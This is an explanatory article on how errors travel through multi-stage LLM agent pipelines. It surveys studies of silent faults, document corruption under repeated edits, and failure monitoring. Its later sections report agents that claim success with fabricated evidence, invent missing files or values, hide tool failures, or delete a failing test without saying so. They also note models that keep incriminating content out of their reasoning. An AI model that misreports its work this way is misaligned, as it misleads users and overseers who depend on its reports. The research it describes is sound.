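The silent faults corrupted every later stage. The numbers in the last column are two less than the pipeline's length, which suggests that stage numbering starts at zero and the error was planted in the second stage. After a tool error, the agent did the calculation by hand, and the error did not reach later stages. When instructions were ambiguous, the agent sometimes guessed the intended operation.

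Chen and colleagues acknowledge that silent faults were bound to travel far in this design, because each stage needs the number from the one before. This partly explains why the damage grew with the length of the pipeline. The experiment does test whether the agent notices and repairs a fault, and it did not do so with the silent kinds. A second version presented the same calculations as a loan application passing through four roles. The silent faults again ruined every run, but the agent now recovered from only 70% of the tool errors, so even a visible error can get through.

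Retrying a stage did not help with the silent faults, because the fault was still there on the second attempt. In a separate test, the agent recovered from 67% of silent and ambiguous faults when it had the correct value from the previous stage and permission to correct the error, but from only 8% when it had permission alone. The agent could evidently repair many of these faults but seldom found them by itself.

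The runs used one Claude model, and the faults came from changes to its prompts. A smaller comparison with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5 produced nearly the same pattern. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment with other companies' models or with real document pipelines.

### Why visible errors stop and silent ones travel

An agent that gets an error message can try another way while it still has the inputs it needs. A visible error may also stop the pipeline until someone deals with it. If the extracted table is missing, the cleaning stage has nothing to open, and if a column has the wrong name, the cleaning script will probably crash.

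An invented defect count of 3 causes no error message or crash, because it is a whole number in the right column and every later operation on it works normally. The cleaning agent's instructions are to use the table, not to question it. Even a careful agent at that stage has little reason to suspect the row, and it cannot check the number without access to the PDF.

An error that is visible in one stage can also be hidden from the next. Suppose the PDF reader returns an error because it cannot read a scan, and the extraction agent makes up a value, as agents sometimes did in experiments by Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford. The error message stays in the extraction stage's trajectory, but the cleaning stage receives only the table, with the made-up value in it. A tool can also hide an error by reporting success when given a placeholder file path, as happened in some runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon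 LLM Agents* (2026).

That study looked at 95 failed runs. In 71 of them, the original fault first damaged the agent's information about the task, such as its plan, a fact sheet or its understanding of what a web page showed. Later steps use this information and may not check it again. In 34 runs, a second fault with a separate cause also contributed to the failure. Two errors can thus pass through a pipeline together, and repairing one may leave the result wrong.

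### How far apart cause and symptom lie

In real workflows, many errors show up at the stage where they occur. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Lifecycle of Failures in Platform-Orchestrated Agentic Workflows*, collected 307 failures from ten workflows on Dify and Coze. Users of these platforms build a workflow by connecting ready-made units called nodes. A node might query a language model, search a collection of documents, run code or choose between two branches. The tasks included program repair, travel planning and market research.

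The team defined the cause of a failure as the earliest node whose correction would have made the run succeed, and compared its position with where the failure became apparent. These were different nodes in 32% of the failures. In more than 10% of the failures, they were over 40% of the workflow's length apart, which would be more than two stages in the five-stage inspection job.

The share was higher for some kinds of node. The failure appeared elsewhere about 40% of the time when the cause lay in a node that used a language model, and 45% of the time when it lay in a node that controlled the order of work. Missing checks on a node's input were one of the most frequent causes of failures that came from the workflow's structure.

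In 68% of these failures, the problem appeared at the same node that caused it. This is less alarming than the result from *OrchestraBench*, where silent faults always spread to the end. The results differ partly because Chen and colleagues planted faults that would affect the next calculation, while Ma and colleagues collected whatever failures occurred, including runs that broke off. Their collection may also leave out errors that nobody noticed. For tasks with no fixed answer, a panel of language models judged whether the output was acceptable, and a plausible report based on twelve invented rows might well have passed.

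### The twelve rows in the final report

To illustrate how the twelve rows affect the inspection job, suppose the 188 readable reports list 564 defects, an average of 3.0 each, and the agent has entered 3 for every scan. All twelve scans are from 2024, as are 18 of the readable reports, which list 90 defects. The other 170 readable reports are from 2025. The paper originals of the scans, which nobody has looked at, list eight defects each.

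| | Readable reports only | With the invented rows | With the true values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports counted | 188 | 200 | 200 |
| Total defects | 564 | 600 | 660 |
| Average per report | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Average in 2024 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 6.2 |
| Average in 2025 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Fall from 2024 to 2025 | 44% | 34% | 55% |

The cleaning stage finds no blanks, and the twelve rows come out looking like the other 188. Even if the extraction agent had marked them as estimates in a separate notes column, the cleaning script might have dropped that column as unnecessary.

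The analysis stage then calculates a total of 600 and an average of 3.0. The average is the same as for the readable reports, because the agent guessed a typical value, so a check that the average looks reasonable would find nothing wrong. The yearly figures are another matter. If a share f of a group's rows are invented, the group's average becomes

(1 − f) × average of the real rows + f × average of the invented rows

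For all the reports, f is 12/200, or 6%. For 2024 it is 12/30, or 40%, so the 2024 average is 0.6 × 5.0 + 0.4 × 3.0 = 4.2. Guesses near the overall average pull every group's average towards it and make differences between years or sites look smaller than they are.

In the writing stage, the agent draws a conclusion from these figures: "The 200 inspections found 600 defects, and the number per inspection fell by about a third between 2024 and 2025." This matches the analysis file, but the readable reports alone show a fall of 44%, and the true fall was 55%. A manager who relied on the agent's conclusion would underestimate how bad 2024 had been.

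Leaving the twelve unreadable rows blank during extraction would not be enough to prevent this kind of damage. If the cleaning script then deleted incomplete rows, the analysis would correctly describe 188 reports, but the writing agent would have no record of the missing twelve. If the script instead replaced the blanks with zeros, the average would fall to 564/200, or about 2.8. Every stage has to pass on the note "unreadable" for the final report to mention it.

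*The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) describes a similar sequence in a financial pipeline. The first stage gives a company's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion, and the second uses the wrong figure to calculate "an 8.3% YoY increase". In the paper's tests, GPT-4o detected 72.0% of hallucinations at the first stage but only 50.9% at the fourth. Each stage received only the text from the previous one, without the source documents, so an obvious thing to try is giving later stages those documents too.

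## How files degrade when an agent rewrites them repeatedly

The twelve invented rows were wrong from the start, and the later stages only passed them on. A later stage can also damage values that were right when it received them. Suppose the cleaning agent has to put all the dates in one format. It can write a short script that changes only the date column, or it can read the table and write out the whole thing again. If it writes out the whole table, the model has to reproduce 200 defect counts that should stay the same, and it could change any of them by mistake.

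Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured this kind of damage in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, using their benchmark DELEGATE-52, which Microsoft Research released in April 2026. It has 310 sets of working files from 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each set contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, about five to ten editing tasks, and 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of distractor files, which are on the same topic but irrelevant to the tasks.

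### An edit and its inverse

Laban and colleagues measured the damage from edits by pairing every edit with an instruction that undoes it. This removed the usual need for a correct version of each edited file. A model that carries out both instructions perfectly ends up with the document it started from, so any difference from that document is damage.

One of the documents is an accounting ledger from Hack Club, a non-profit. The first instruction tells the model to split the ledger into a separate file for each expense category. The second tells it to merge those files back into one, in date order. The merged ledger should have the same transactions and amounts as the original, so comparing the two will show whether a payment is missing, but not which edit lost it.

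In symbols, a model receives the original document s and a forward instruction x→, and produces a transformed document t. It then receives t and the backward instruction x←, and produces a reconstruction ŝ:

t = LLM(s; x→)

ŝ = LLM(t; x←)

These two interactions make one round trip. A full run has ten round trips, each of which starts from the document that the previous one returned. The reconstruction score after k interactions is

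RS@k(s) = sim(s, ŝₖ⸝₂)

where ŝₖ⸝₂ is the document after k/2 round trips and sim is a measure of similarity from 0 to 1 (given below as 0 to 100). The comparison is always with the original, so the score reflects all the damage up to that point.

Laban and colleagues wrote a separate similarity program for each field. The recipe program gives 40% of the weight to ingredients, 40% to steps and 20% to tips. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg has no effect, but changing it to 800 g lowers the score.

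Each interaction runs in a new session with no record of the earlier ones, so errors can carry over only through the files, as in a pipeline that gives each stage a fresh context.

The method works only for edits that a second instruction can reverse, which excludes summaries and open-ended rewriting. A model could also score well by making hardly any changes, since there would be little to undo. To test for this, Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 judge 12,409 individual edits. The models had attempted at least part of the instruction in 93.8% of them, but only part in 16.7%, so the scores may be slightly too high.

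### Results for 19 models

Every model lost content over the 20 interactions. The table gives the scores of eight of them and the mean for all 19.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.2 | 74.9 | 66.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
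| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |
| GPT 5 Nano | 30.3 | 11.4 | 10.0 |
| Mean of all 19 | 82.8 | 58.3 | 49.6 |

The best three models lost 25 points on average. This figure is a weighted measure of lost content, not the share of edits that contained a mistake, although IT Brew's *Microsoft says LLMs degrade documents during long workflows* reported that the models corrupted data "about one-quarter of the time".

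Laban and colleagues counted a model as ready for delegated work in a field if it still scored at least 98 after 20 interactions. Python code was the only one of the 52 fields in which most models (17 of 19) were ready. Gemini 3.1 Pro was ready in 11 fields. Models generally did better with repetitive, highly structured documents than with ordinary prose, but a regular layout did not guarantee a high score. In single round trips with GPT 5.2, the category that includes accounting ledgers averaged 91.5, compared with 97.3 for science and engineering files.

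A short test can be a poor predictor of how models perform over a long run. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip, but were nearly 16 points apart after ten.

The newest model in the experiment dates from March 2026, and models had been improving quickly before then. GPT 5.4 came 16 months after the version of GPT 4o that scored 14.7. Today's models may well do better, but nobody appears to have published DELEGATE-52 scores for any model released since April 2026. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* covers newer models, including Gemini 4 Neon, which had the best score (43.1%) on a test of reasoning over spreadsheets, but that test does not measure whether repeated editing damages a file.

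### Larger documents and unrelated files

Laban and colleagues also tested GPT 5.4 on documents from five fields, each in versions of different lengths. After one round trip, documents of about 1,000 tokens scored 97.3 and those of about 10,000 scored 90.1. After ten, the scores were 91.4 and 59.9. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 after ten.

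An agent might therefore do less damage if it edited a long table in pieces. A program should probably do the splitting and merging, because tasks that involved these steps were among the harder ones for GPT 5.2, though the correlation was weak.

The distractor files also did more harm over time. After one round trip, GPT 5.4 scored 94.3 with them and 94.7 without them. After ten, it scored 71.5 with them and 77.8 without them. This is a reason to be cautious about giving every later stage the source documents. Unlike the distractors, source documents can help an agent correct an error, but a stage that does not need them may edit less accurately with them in its context.

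### Constant compounding

The simplest forecast for a long run adapts the independent-step formula from single steps to the content of a file. If each round trip preserves the same share r of what remains, the score after m round trips is

100 × rᵐ

For GPT 5.4, the first round trip gives r = 0.943. The last row of the table comes from a separate experiment with runs of 100 interactions.

| Round trips | Forecast at a constant rate | Measured score |
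|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3 | 94.3 |
| 3 | 83.9 | 85.4 |
| 5 | 74.6 | 79.4 |
| 7 | 66.3 | 74.6 |
| 10 | 55.6 | 71.5 |
| 50 | 5.3 | 58.7 |

The forecast predicts more loss than occurred for all 19 models. GPT 5.4 lost 5.7% of the content in the first round trip, but only 0.8% of the remaining content in the tenth.

Part of the reason is that most document sets have fewer than ten editing tasks, so a run of ten round trips has to repeat some. In a separate test by Laban and colleagues, GPT 5.4 scored 87.1 after repeating a single pair of instructions ten times, and 66.9 after working through a mixture of tasks on the same documents. New tasks seem to introduce new kinds of error, while repeating a task seems to change the document little after the first attempt.

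Averaging probably also plays a part. Suppose half the documents lose nothing and the other half keep 88.6% of their content in each round trip. The average after one round trip is 94.3, as for GPT 5.4. After ten, the first half is still at 100 and the second has fallen to about 30, so the average is 65. It would be 56 if every document kept 94.3% each time. The difference between Python and most other fields suggests that real documents vary in this way.

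In the 100-interaction runs, GPT 5.4 lost 20 points in the first five round trips, 13.5 in the next 20 and 7.5 in the last 25. The other three models in this experiment ended with scores between 33.3 and 50.4. Laban and colleagues saw no sign that the losses would stop.

The early scores are more relevant than the later ones for a pipeline like the inspection job. The table passes through only a few stages, each doing something different to it, so the slower losses from repeated tasks may never apply. GPT 5.4 had lost nearly 11 points after four interactions.

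### A few large losses

The average scores fall smoothly, but an individual document comes back almost intact from many round trips, and then a single one removes or spoils a large part of it. Laban and colleagues call a drop of at least 10 points in one round trip a critical failure. These drops account for about 81% of GPT 5.4's total losses and 86% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

By the end of the 20 interactions, 55% of GPT 5.4's runs and 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's had had at least one critical failure. On average, a GPT 5.4 run lost 26.4 points to critical failures and 6.3 to smaller drops. (These add up to more than the final loss because some round trips recover a few points.) Since 45% of the runs had no critical failures, the rest must have lost about 48 points to them on average.

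An average loss of 6% in one round trip can be spread unevenly across documents. With GPT 5.4, about one document in seven had a critical failure in the first round trip, and most of the others had much less damage. A user who tries the pipeline on two or three tables could easily see no serious problem.

The losses also differ in kind. To separate missing content from altered content, Laban and colleagues counted the elements in each document, such as the entries in a ledger, before and after a round trip. If the original has n elements and the reconstruction has n′, then

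coverage = min(n′/n, 1)

deletion = 1 − coverage

alteration = coverage − score

Suppose an agent receives a table with 200 rows, returns 190, and scores 0.80. Coverage is 190/200, or 0.95, so deletion accounts for 0.05 of the 0.20 loss and alteration for the other 0.15.

By this measure, deletion made up 70% to 73% of the losses for GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but 22% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The method probably understates deletion, because a model that drops one row and invents another leaves the count unchanged. In a separate classification of individual failures, the models differed less, and deletion made up 28% to 43%.

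Damage from a strong model is harder to notice than damage from a weak one. If a weak model returns a table with 140 rows instead of 200, someone may see that it is too short. If a strong model returns all 200 rows but changes some of the defect counts, the table looks the same as a correct one.

### What happened when the models had tools

In the main experiment, the models had no tools and had to write out every edited file themselves. Laban and colleagues repeated it with four models in a basic harness that let them read, write and delete files and run Python code. All four ended with lower scores than they had without tools.

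| Model | Without tools, after 20 interactions | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 71.5 | 68.3 |
| GPT 5.2 | 66.1 | 63.4 |
| GPT 5.1 | 60.5 | 52.1 |
| GPT 4.1 | 49.5 | 40.4 |

This happened even though the agents could leave the distractor files unopened, and usually did. One likely reason is that the tool calls lengthened the context, using two to five times as many input tokens. Another is that the agents often did not take advantage of the tools. GPT 5.4 made 45% of its edits with code alone and 49% by writing out the file. For GPT 4.1, the figures were 10% and 75%. The harness had no search-and-replace tool, so an agent had to write a program to change one passage without touching the rest.

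Programs also have less opportunity to help in the benchmark than in many real jobs. Laban and colleagues left out tasks that a short program could do by itself, such as sorting a spreadsheet, because they wanted tasks that require understanding the text. Putting 200 dates in the same format is much closer to the tasks they left out.

Some press reports overstated the result. The paper did not evaluate Copilot, as Futurism noted in *Microsoft AI Researchers Just Discovered Something*, but Clubic wrote in *Microsoft teste 52 scénarios pro sur les agents IA* that wrapping a model in an agent such as Microsoft's Copilot Cowork improves nothing.

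The researchers' response, Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with little human intervention between steps, and its harness as a simplified one that does not represent production systems. The researchers write that production systems can reduce the losses through verification loops (in which the system checks and corrects its work), coordination between components, and tools designed for a particular field. They add that the benchmark does not measure whether the user got a useful result.

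The objection about the harness is fair, since a harness with five simple tools is very different from a product designed for accountants. But the clarification gives no scores for a production system, so we still don't know how much these measures would help. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a different test, in which an agent had to repair a spreadsheet formula and keep evidence of the file before and after the repair. Claude Code changed the spreadsheet before it had recorded all the required evidence, and scored 0.45. A harness that kept a list of unmet requirements and audited the result scored 0.87. This is encouraging, but it is a single case from the harness's own developers, and it concerns missing evidence, not damaged content.

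### Editing by program

The main DELEGATE-52 results apply most directly to pipelines in which a model writes out whole files. When a script changes only the date column, the model doesn't have to reproduce the defect counts, so it cannot miscopy them. The benefit of using a script should be greater for long files. *LEDGER* (2026), which describes a system for editing long documents, notes that regenerating one in full would take 5,000 to 100,000 output tokens, however small the edit.

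The experiment with tools does not test this advantage well, because the agents wrote out many of the files themselves instead of editing them with code. Laban and colleagues do not report separate scores for the edits made with code. GPT 5.4 used code more than GPT 4.1, and its score fell less when it had tools. This is consistent with a benefit from editing with code, but GPT 5.4 is also a stronger model in other ways.

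Editing a file with a program can damage it too. A Word document is a compressed archive of files in XML, a text format with labelled parts. *WordInferBench* (2026) describes agents that unpacked the archive, edited the XML with a script and packed it up again. The script could rename labels that other parts of the document still referred to. Word might then fail to open the file, or open it and discard the changes without warning. *DocOps* (2026), a benchmark of 210 editing tasks on files in their original formats, also lists failure to preserve a document's structure as a recurring problem for agents.

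The inspection table can be a plain text file, which avoids most of these format problems. The script can still contain a mistake, which it will repeat in every row where it applies. If it reads 03/04/2025 as 4 March when the inspector meant 3 April, it will swap the day and month in every date whose day is 12 or lower, and the defect counts will still be correct.

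## Why a failed run can end with a report of success

In the faulty run of the inspection job, the extraction agent reports that it has processed all 200 PDFs, although it could not read twelve of them. Such a report can be an honest mistake if nothing in the agent's context showed a problem. It can also come from an agent that received an error message, invented the missing values, and reported neither the error nor the invention. Telling these cases apart requires knowing when the run went wrong and what information the agent had at that point.

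### Three points in a failed run

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced this through 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands in a terminal. Automated tests check only the final state of the machine, so a confident closing message does not affect the result. The team combined seven models with three harnesses and kept 89 tasks on which they could compare all 21 combinations. This left 1,794 usable runs, of which 610 succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels for each run, and then two people read the whole trajectory and decided every label. Their agreement was high (Cohen's kappa of 0.78 to 0.94, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

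For each failed run, the annotators marked three steps:

- **The decisive error** is the mistake that determined the failure. The annotators identified it with hindsight, and it is not always the first mistake in the run.
- **Lock-in** is the point after which the agent never got back to a correct path. This means only that nobody saw the run recover, not that recovery was impossible.
- **The first visible sign** is the earliest outward evidence of the error, such as an error message.

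The median failed run lasted 27 steps. The median decisive error came at step 7, lock-in at about step 12 and the first visible sign, in runs that showed one, at about step 16.

Subtracting these medians would misstate how long agents had to repair their mistakes. The median interval between the decisive error and lock-in was only one step. About 39% of decisive errors left no interval, while 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

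In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a Git repository, which is a folder whose history the program Git tracks. At step 2, the agent ran a command to find the repository and move into it. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent made the decisive error of taking the empty output as success. By step 6, it had settled on the wrong folder, and it then wrote all the pages there without receiving an error message. At step 23, it tried to add the finished site to Git and got an error because the folder was not a repository. If the job had ended at step 22, the agent could have reported a finished website, and no error message in its context would have contradicted the report.

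The visible sign appeared only because the task required Git at the end. Many failed runs have no final step that exposes the failure. In the TRAVERSE study, 84.1% of failed runs end on a step that looks correct. In the inspection job, the decisive error is the first invented row. Lock-in happens when the extraction stage ends, because no later stage opens a PDF. The first visible sign may be a complaint from someone who has the paper originals.

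Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a second model could catch failures as they happened. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the opening part of a run, without knowing how it ended, and judged whether the run had already locked in. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it detected only 18.2% of the locked-in cases when given just the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the task's requirements. The requirements helped most where the agent had ignored an instruction, raising detection from 3% to 22%. Even so, the monitor flagged fewer than 9% of failures before lock-in, so it mostly confirmed failures that had already happened.

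### What caused the decisive errors

The table gives the causes that Zhao and colleagues found, with a hypothetical example of each from the inspection job.

| Cause | Share of decisive errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | 30.7% | The agent assumes that every PDF contains readable text |
| Missing knowledge | 24.0% | The agent does not know how to extract text from a scan |
| Neglected instruction | 14.9% | The agent forgets to mark scans "unreadable" |
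| Poor execution of a reasonable plan | 8.8% | The agent tries text recognition but sets it up wrongly |
| External obstacle | 8.8% | A PDF is locked with a password |
| Misread output | 4.4% | The agent takes an empty page to mean that there were no defects |
| Ignored warning | 4.1% | The PDF reader warns of missing pages, and the agent carries on |
| Acting too early | 3.7% | The agent writes the table before looking at the extracted text |
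| Other | 0.6% | |

Zhao and colleagues class five of these causes as epistemic, meaning that the agent had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it. The five are false premises, neglected instructions, misread output, ignored warnings and acting too early. Together they account for 57.9% of decisive errors overall, and for 44% to 80% in each of the 21 combinations of model and harness.

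An agent that acts on a false premise can run a check that passes even though the task has failed. In one run, an agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a shared folder at /srv/shared. It tried to use sudo, a program that runs commands with administrator rights, and received the message "sudo: not found", which means only that the program is missing. The agent concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder, so it created one somewhere else and set the access rules there. It then checked the rules on this wrong folder and found them all in place.

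Yang and colleagues found similar mistakes in real programming sessions. One agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy but still running the old version. The team classified 339 disputed claims from cases where a user challenged an agent's report and the agent then admitted or corrected the problem. In 69.3% of these claims, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, sometimes after making real edits and passing tests. An agent can therefore give a false report by treating real evidence as proof of something it doesn't show.

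### What agents did after lock-in

Few agents stopped when a run could no longer succeed. Zhao and colleagues sorted the failed runs by what the agent mainly did after that point.

| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of all steps after lock-in | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran checks that could not change the result | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Tried to repair the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
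| Stopped soon afterwards | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Claimed success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Fabricated success occurred in 26% of failed runs, including those where it appeared alongside other behaviours. In 84% of these cases it began at or after lock-in, and the median start was the lock-in step. Zhao and colleagues conclude that fabrication is a response to failure rather than its cause.

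That is plausible, but the timing may partly result from how lock-in is defined. An agent that starts to invent evidence has often stopped working on the real task, so annotators would tend to mark lock-in at the same step. In the other 16% of cases, fabrication began earlier and may have contributed to the failure.

In 71% of successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed ones. Visible error signals were about equally common in successful runs (74%) and failed runs (72%), but agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of successful runs and in only 37% of failed runs before lock-in.

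This comparison somewhat favours the successful runs, because their agents had the whole run to respond. The errors in those runs may also have been easier to fix. Still, the difference is large, which suggests that a visible error message is often not enough to make an agent change its approach.

The seven models date from 2025, and the best combination passed only 45% of the tasks. Newer agents may fail less often or in different ways. The study also excluded runs that timed out or stopped partway, and its tasks are very different from reading inspection reports.

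### When the agent cannot do what the user asked

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, come closer to the twelve unreadable scans. They made part of each job impossible and looked at whether the agent told the user. They borrow the term "upward deception" from research on organizations, where it refers to subordinates who hide bad news from their superiors. For a goal g, a trajectory τ and a final report R_f, they define it as

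Φ(R_f, g) > Φ(τ, g)

where Φ is 1 if the task appears to have succeeded and 0 if it appears to have failed. The inequality holds only when the report looks like a success and the trajectory shows a failure. Despite the name, this definition includes nothing about what the agent knew or intended, and it is very close to false completion.

The benchmark has 200 tasks from fields such as medicine, economics and law. Guo and colleagues tested 11 models on them and had GPT-5 judge the results. The table shows how often the agents hid the problem in each of five situations.

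| Situation | What counts as hiding it | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file is broken | Answering without reporting the failure | 62.5% | 27.5% (GPT-4.1) | 97.5% (Kimi K2) |
| The file lacks the necessary information | Answering without reporting the gap | 76.4% | 55.0% (Llama 3.1) | 90.0% (Kimi K2) |
| The file is unreadable, but a similarly named one can be read | Using the other file without disclosing it | 53.6% | 2.5% (Llama 3.1) | 90.0% (GLM-4.5) |
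| There is no tool for downloading the file | Not reporting the failed download | 72.1% | 30.0% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 97.5% (Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus) |
| The file to download does not exist | Not reporting the failed download | 60.7% | 0% (GPT-5) | 82.5% (DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus) |

When a file did not exist, agents often wrote it themselves. One task required a government white paper on AI security from 2027, which does not exist, and an analysis of it. In Guo and colleagues' example, the agent notes in its reasoning that it cannot find the document and will create the content. It saves its own text under the requested file name, analyses it and reports that it has finished both parts of the task.

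On average, agents passed off an invented file as real in 45.0% of the tasks with a nonexistent document and 22.3% of those with no download tool. Guo and colleagues did not count a file if it, or the agent's reply, gave any hint that the content was synthetic. GPT-5 also often invented files, but it labelled them as synthetic, so its rate for nonexistent documents was 0%.

An invented source can do more damage in a pipeline than an invented value. If a later stage compares the analysis with the invented white paper, the two will agree because the same agent wrote both.

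Guo and colleagues then changed the instructions for three models whose answers had concealed failures especially often. Some of the original tasks required a strict answer format, such as one option from a list. The researchers used others to test an explicit instruction not to guess or simulate, and to report any problems.

| Share of tasks in which the agent hid the problem | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | Kimi K2 | GLM-4.5 |
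|---|---|---|---|
| With a strict answer format | 87.5% | 95.0% | 87.5% |
| Without it | 47.5% | 72.5% | 52.5% |
| Without the honesty instruction | 63.8% | 83.3% | 77.5% |
| With it | 25.0% | 50.0% | 30.0% |

A strict format may not allow the answer "I could not open the file". The extracted table in the inspection job would have the same defect if its rules required a number in every row and did not allow "unreadable". The honesty instruction reduced concealment by 33 to 48 percentage points, but agents explicitly told to report problems still hid them in a quarter to a half of the tasks.

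In the 2026 version of *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo and colleagues also gave an agent a tool only for reporting failure. When the reading tool was broken, the share of unreported failures fell from 92.5% to 25.0%. When the file could be read but lacked the information, the share fell only from 90.0% to 67.5%. The instruction that Kaynar and colleagues tried did not help when the data was partial. Agents seem more likely to admit a problem when it is obvious and they have a standard way to report it.

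### When the agent could have finished

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on long but feasible tasks, because impossible ones may seem like a trap. Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five jobs in which the agent must review a set of files, such as a collection of mathematical proofs or the code of a payments service. All the tools work, and the files fit within each model's context window. The 12 models include Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, all much newer than those in the other two experiments.

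Smyth and colleagues counted a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the tool output. By this lenient measure, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The agent explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% of these incomplete runs, did not mention the gap in another 27.5%, and admitted it in only 19.6%. The share of incomplete runs with a misleading report ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

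The missing work affected the results. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects planted in their files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed even more (76.8%), but their users knew that defects might remain.

Nolan (2026), *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, describes a case similar to those in OverclaimBench. A user reportedly gave Claude Code 80 files to check and fix, and it reported that all 80 were done after opening 11. The story reached Nolan through the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and a single anecdote can't show how common the problem is. The benchmark's rates are not typical either, because Smyth and colleagues designed the jobs to be demanding and adjusted them until they produced the behaviour, mostly by testing Claude Opus.

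### Mistake, learned habit or deception

Researchers disagree about what to call these reports, partly because there are at least three explanations for them.

The simplest explanation is that the agent misread the evidence. This fits the cases of the website in the wrong folder and the service that was healthy but out of date. It fits OverclaimBench less well, since an agent that has not opened a file has no output from that file to misread. An agent could still lose track of which files it had opened, or rely on a subagent (a helper agent that does part of the work) that had skipped some of them. But neither requiring nor forbidding subagents solved the problem. Agents covered more files when they had to delegate, but at least 83% of their incomplete reviews were still misleading.

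Training may also have taught models to finish tasks, or to appear to. Guo and colleagues suggest that developers reward answers that look helpful and complete more than admissions of failure. Kalai and colleagues similarly argue that most tests reward a guess over a blank. Tool errors also arrive as short pieces of text with no special weight, so the model can continue as if they were minor.

Smyth and colleagues describe two ways in which training could have this effect. If the graders cannot tell a finished job from a convincing report of one, training rewards the report. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that the models always finished them. Doing the work and claiming to have done it would then have earned the same reward, and the difference would appear only on longer jobs. OpenAI has attributed false claims by its model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts which looked successful.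 Yang and colleagues mention a related case, in which a model trained to predict tool outputs began adding assurances of success to its predictions. This raised its scores from an automatic judge without making the predictions more accurate.

The third explanation is that the agent knowingly deceives the user. Guo and colleagues argue that their results go beyond hallucination because the trajectories often show the agent recognizing a failure and then choosing a substitute. In some logs, the agent's program printed "Dose found: None" or "Extracted value: None", and the agent then answered with a specific number. Lacsina writes in *AI that lies?* that a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research lists false claims of completed tasks among its examples of scheming, which means deliberately misleading users in pursuit of a hidden objective. OpenAI said it had seen no widespread harmful scheming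 in products such as ChatGPT.

Nothing in the file tasks points to a hidden objective. An agent that invents a white paper appears to be trying to give the user what they asked for. It may still be deceiving the user in the narrower sense of knowingly making a false statement, which does not require a hidden objective.

The last two explanations can also both be true. Training may explain why a model tends to report success, while deception depends on whether the model recognized that the report was false.

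### What would settle the question

A trajectory shows whether the agent had evidence against its report in context when it wrote the report. If it had none, the report was a mistake. Even if it had some, the agent may have overlooked that evidence, so the trajectory alone cannot establish deception.

Reasoning that contradicts the report is stronger evidence. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that had to update a set of software tests. In its reasoning, the agent noted that it had removed a failing test but that most of the core functionality was intact. It then reported that it had converted the tests, without mentioning the removal. The agent was clearly aware of the missing test, but it is harder to say whether it left this out to mislead the user or because it had treated the test as a minor detail.

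Zhang found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of 8,600 real programming sessions. Yang and colleagues found a much higher rate, but the two results are compatible because Zhang counted only severe cases, while Yang and colleagues counted even a wrong number of items on a to-do list.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. An agent could therefore hide a failure from the user without admitting it in its reasoning, so the absence of an admission is weak evidence that the agent hid nothing.

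Experiments that change one condition at a time could separate the explanations further:

| If false reports become rarer when ... | this would support ... |
|---|---|
| tools describe failures more clearly | misread evidence |
| the agent has an accepted way to report failure, or training rewards it for doing so | a learned habit of finishing |
| the agent has reason to expect that someone will check its claims | knowing deception |

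None of these tests would be conclusive. A tool for reporting failure also reminds the agent that failure is possible, and a model might learn from training to be more careful when it expects a check, without recognizing any particular claim as false. The existing results fit a learned habit best, because removing a strict format or adding a failure tool made a large difference, but they leave many false reports unexplained.

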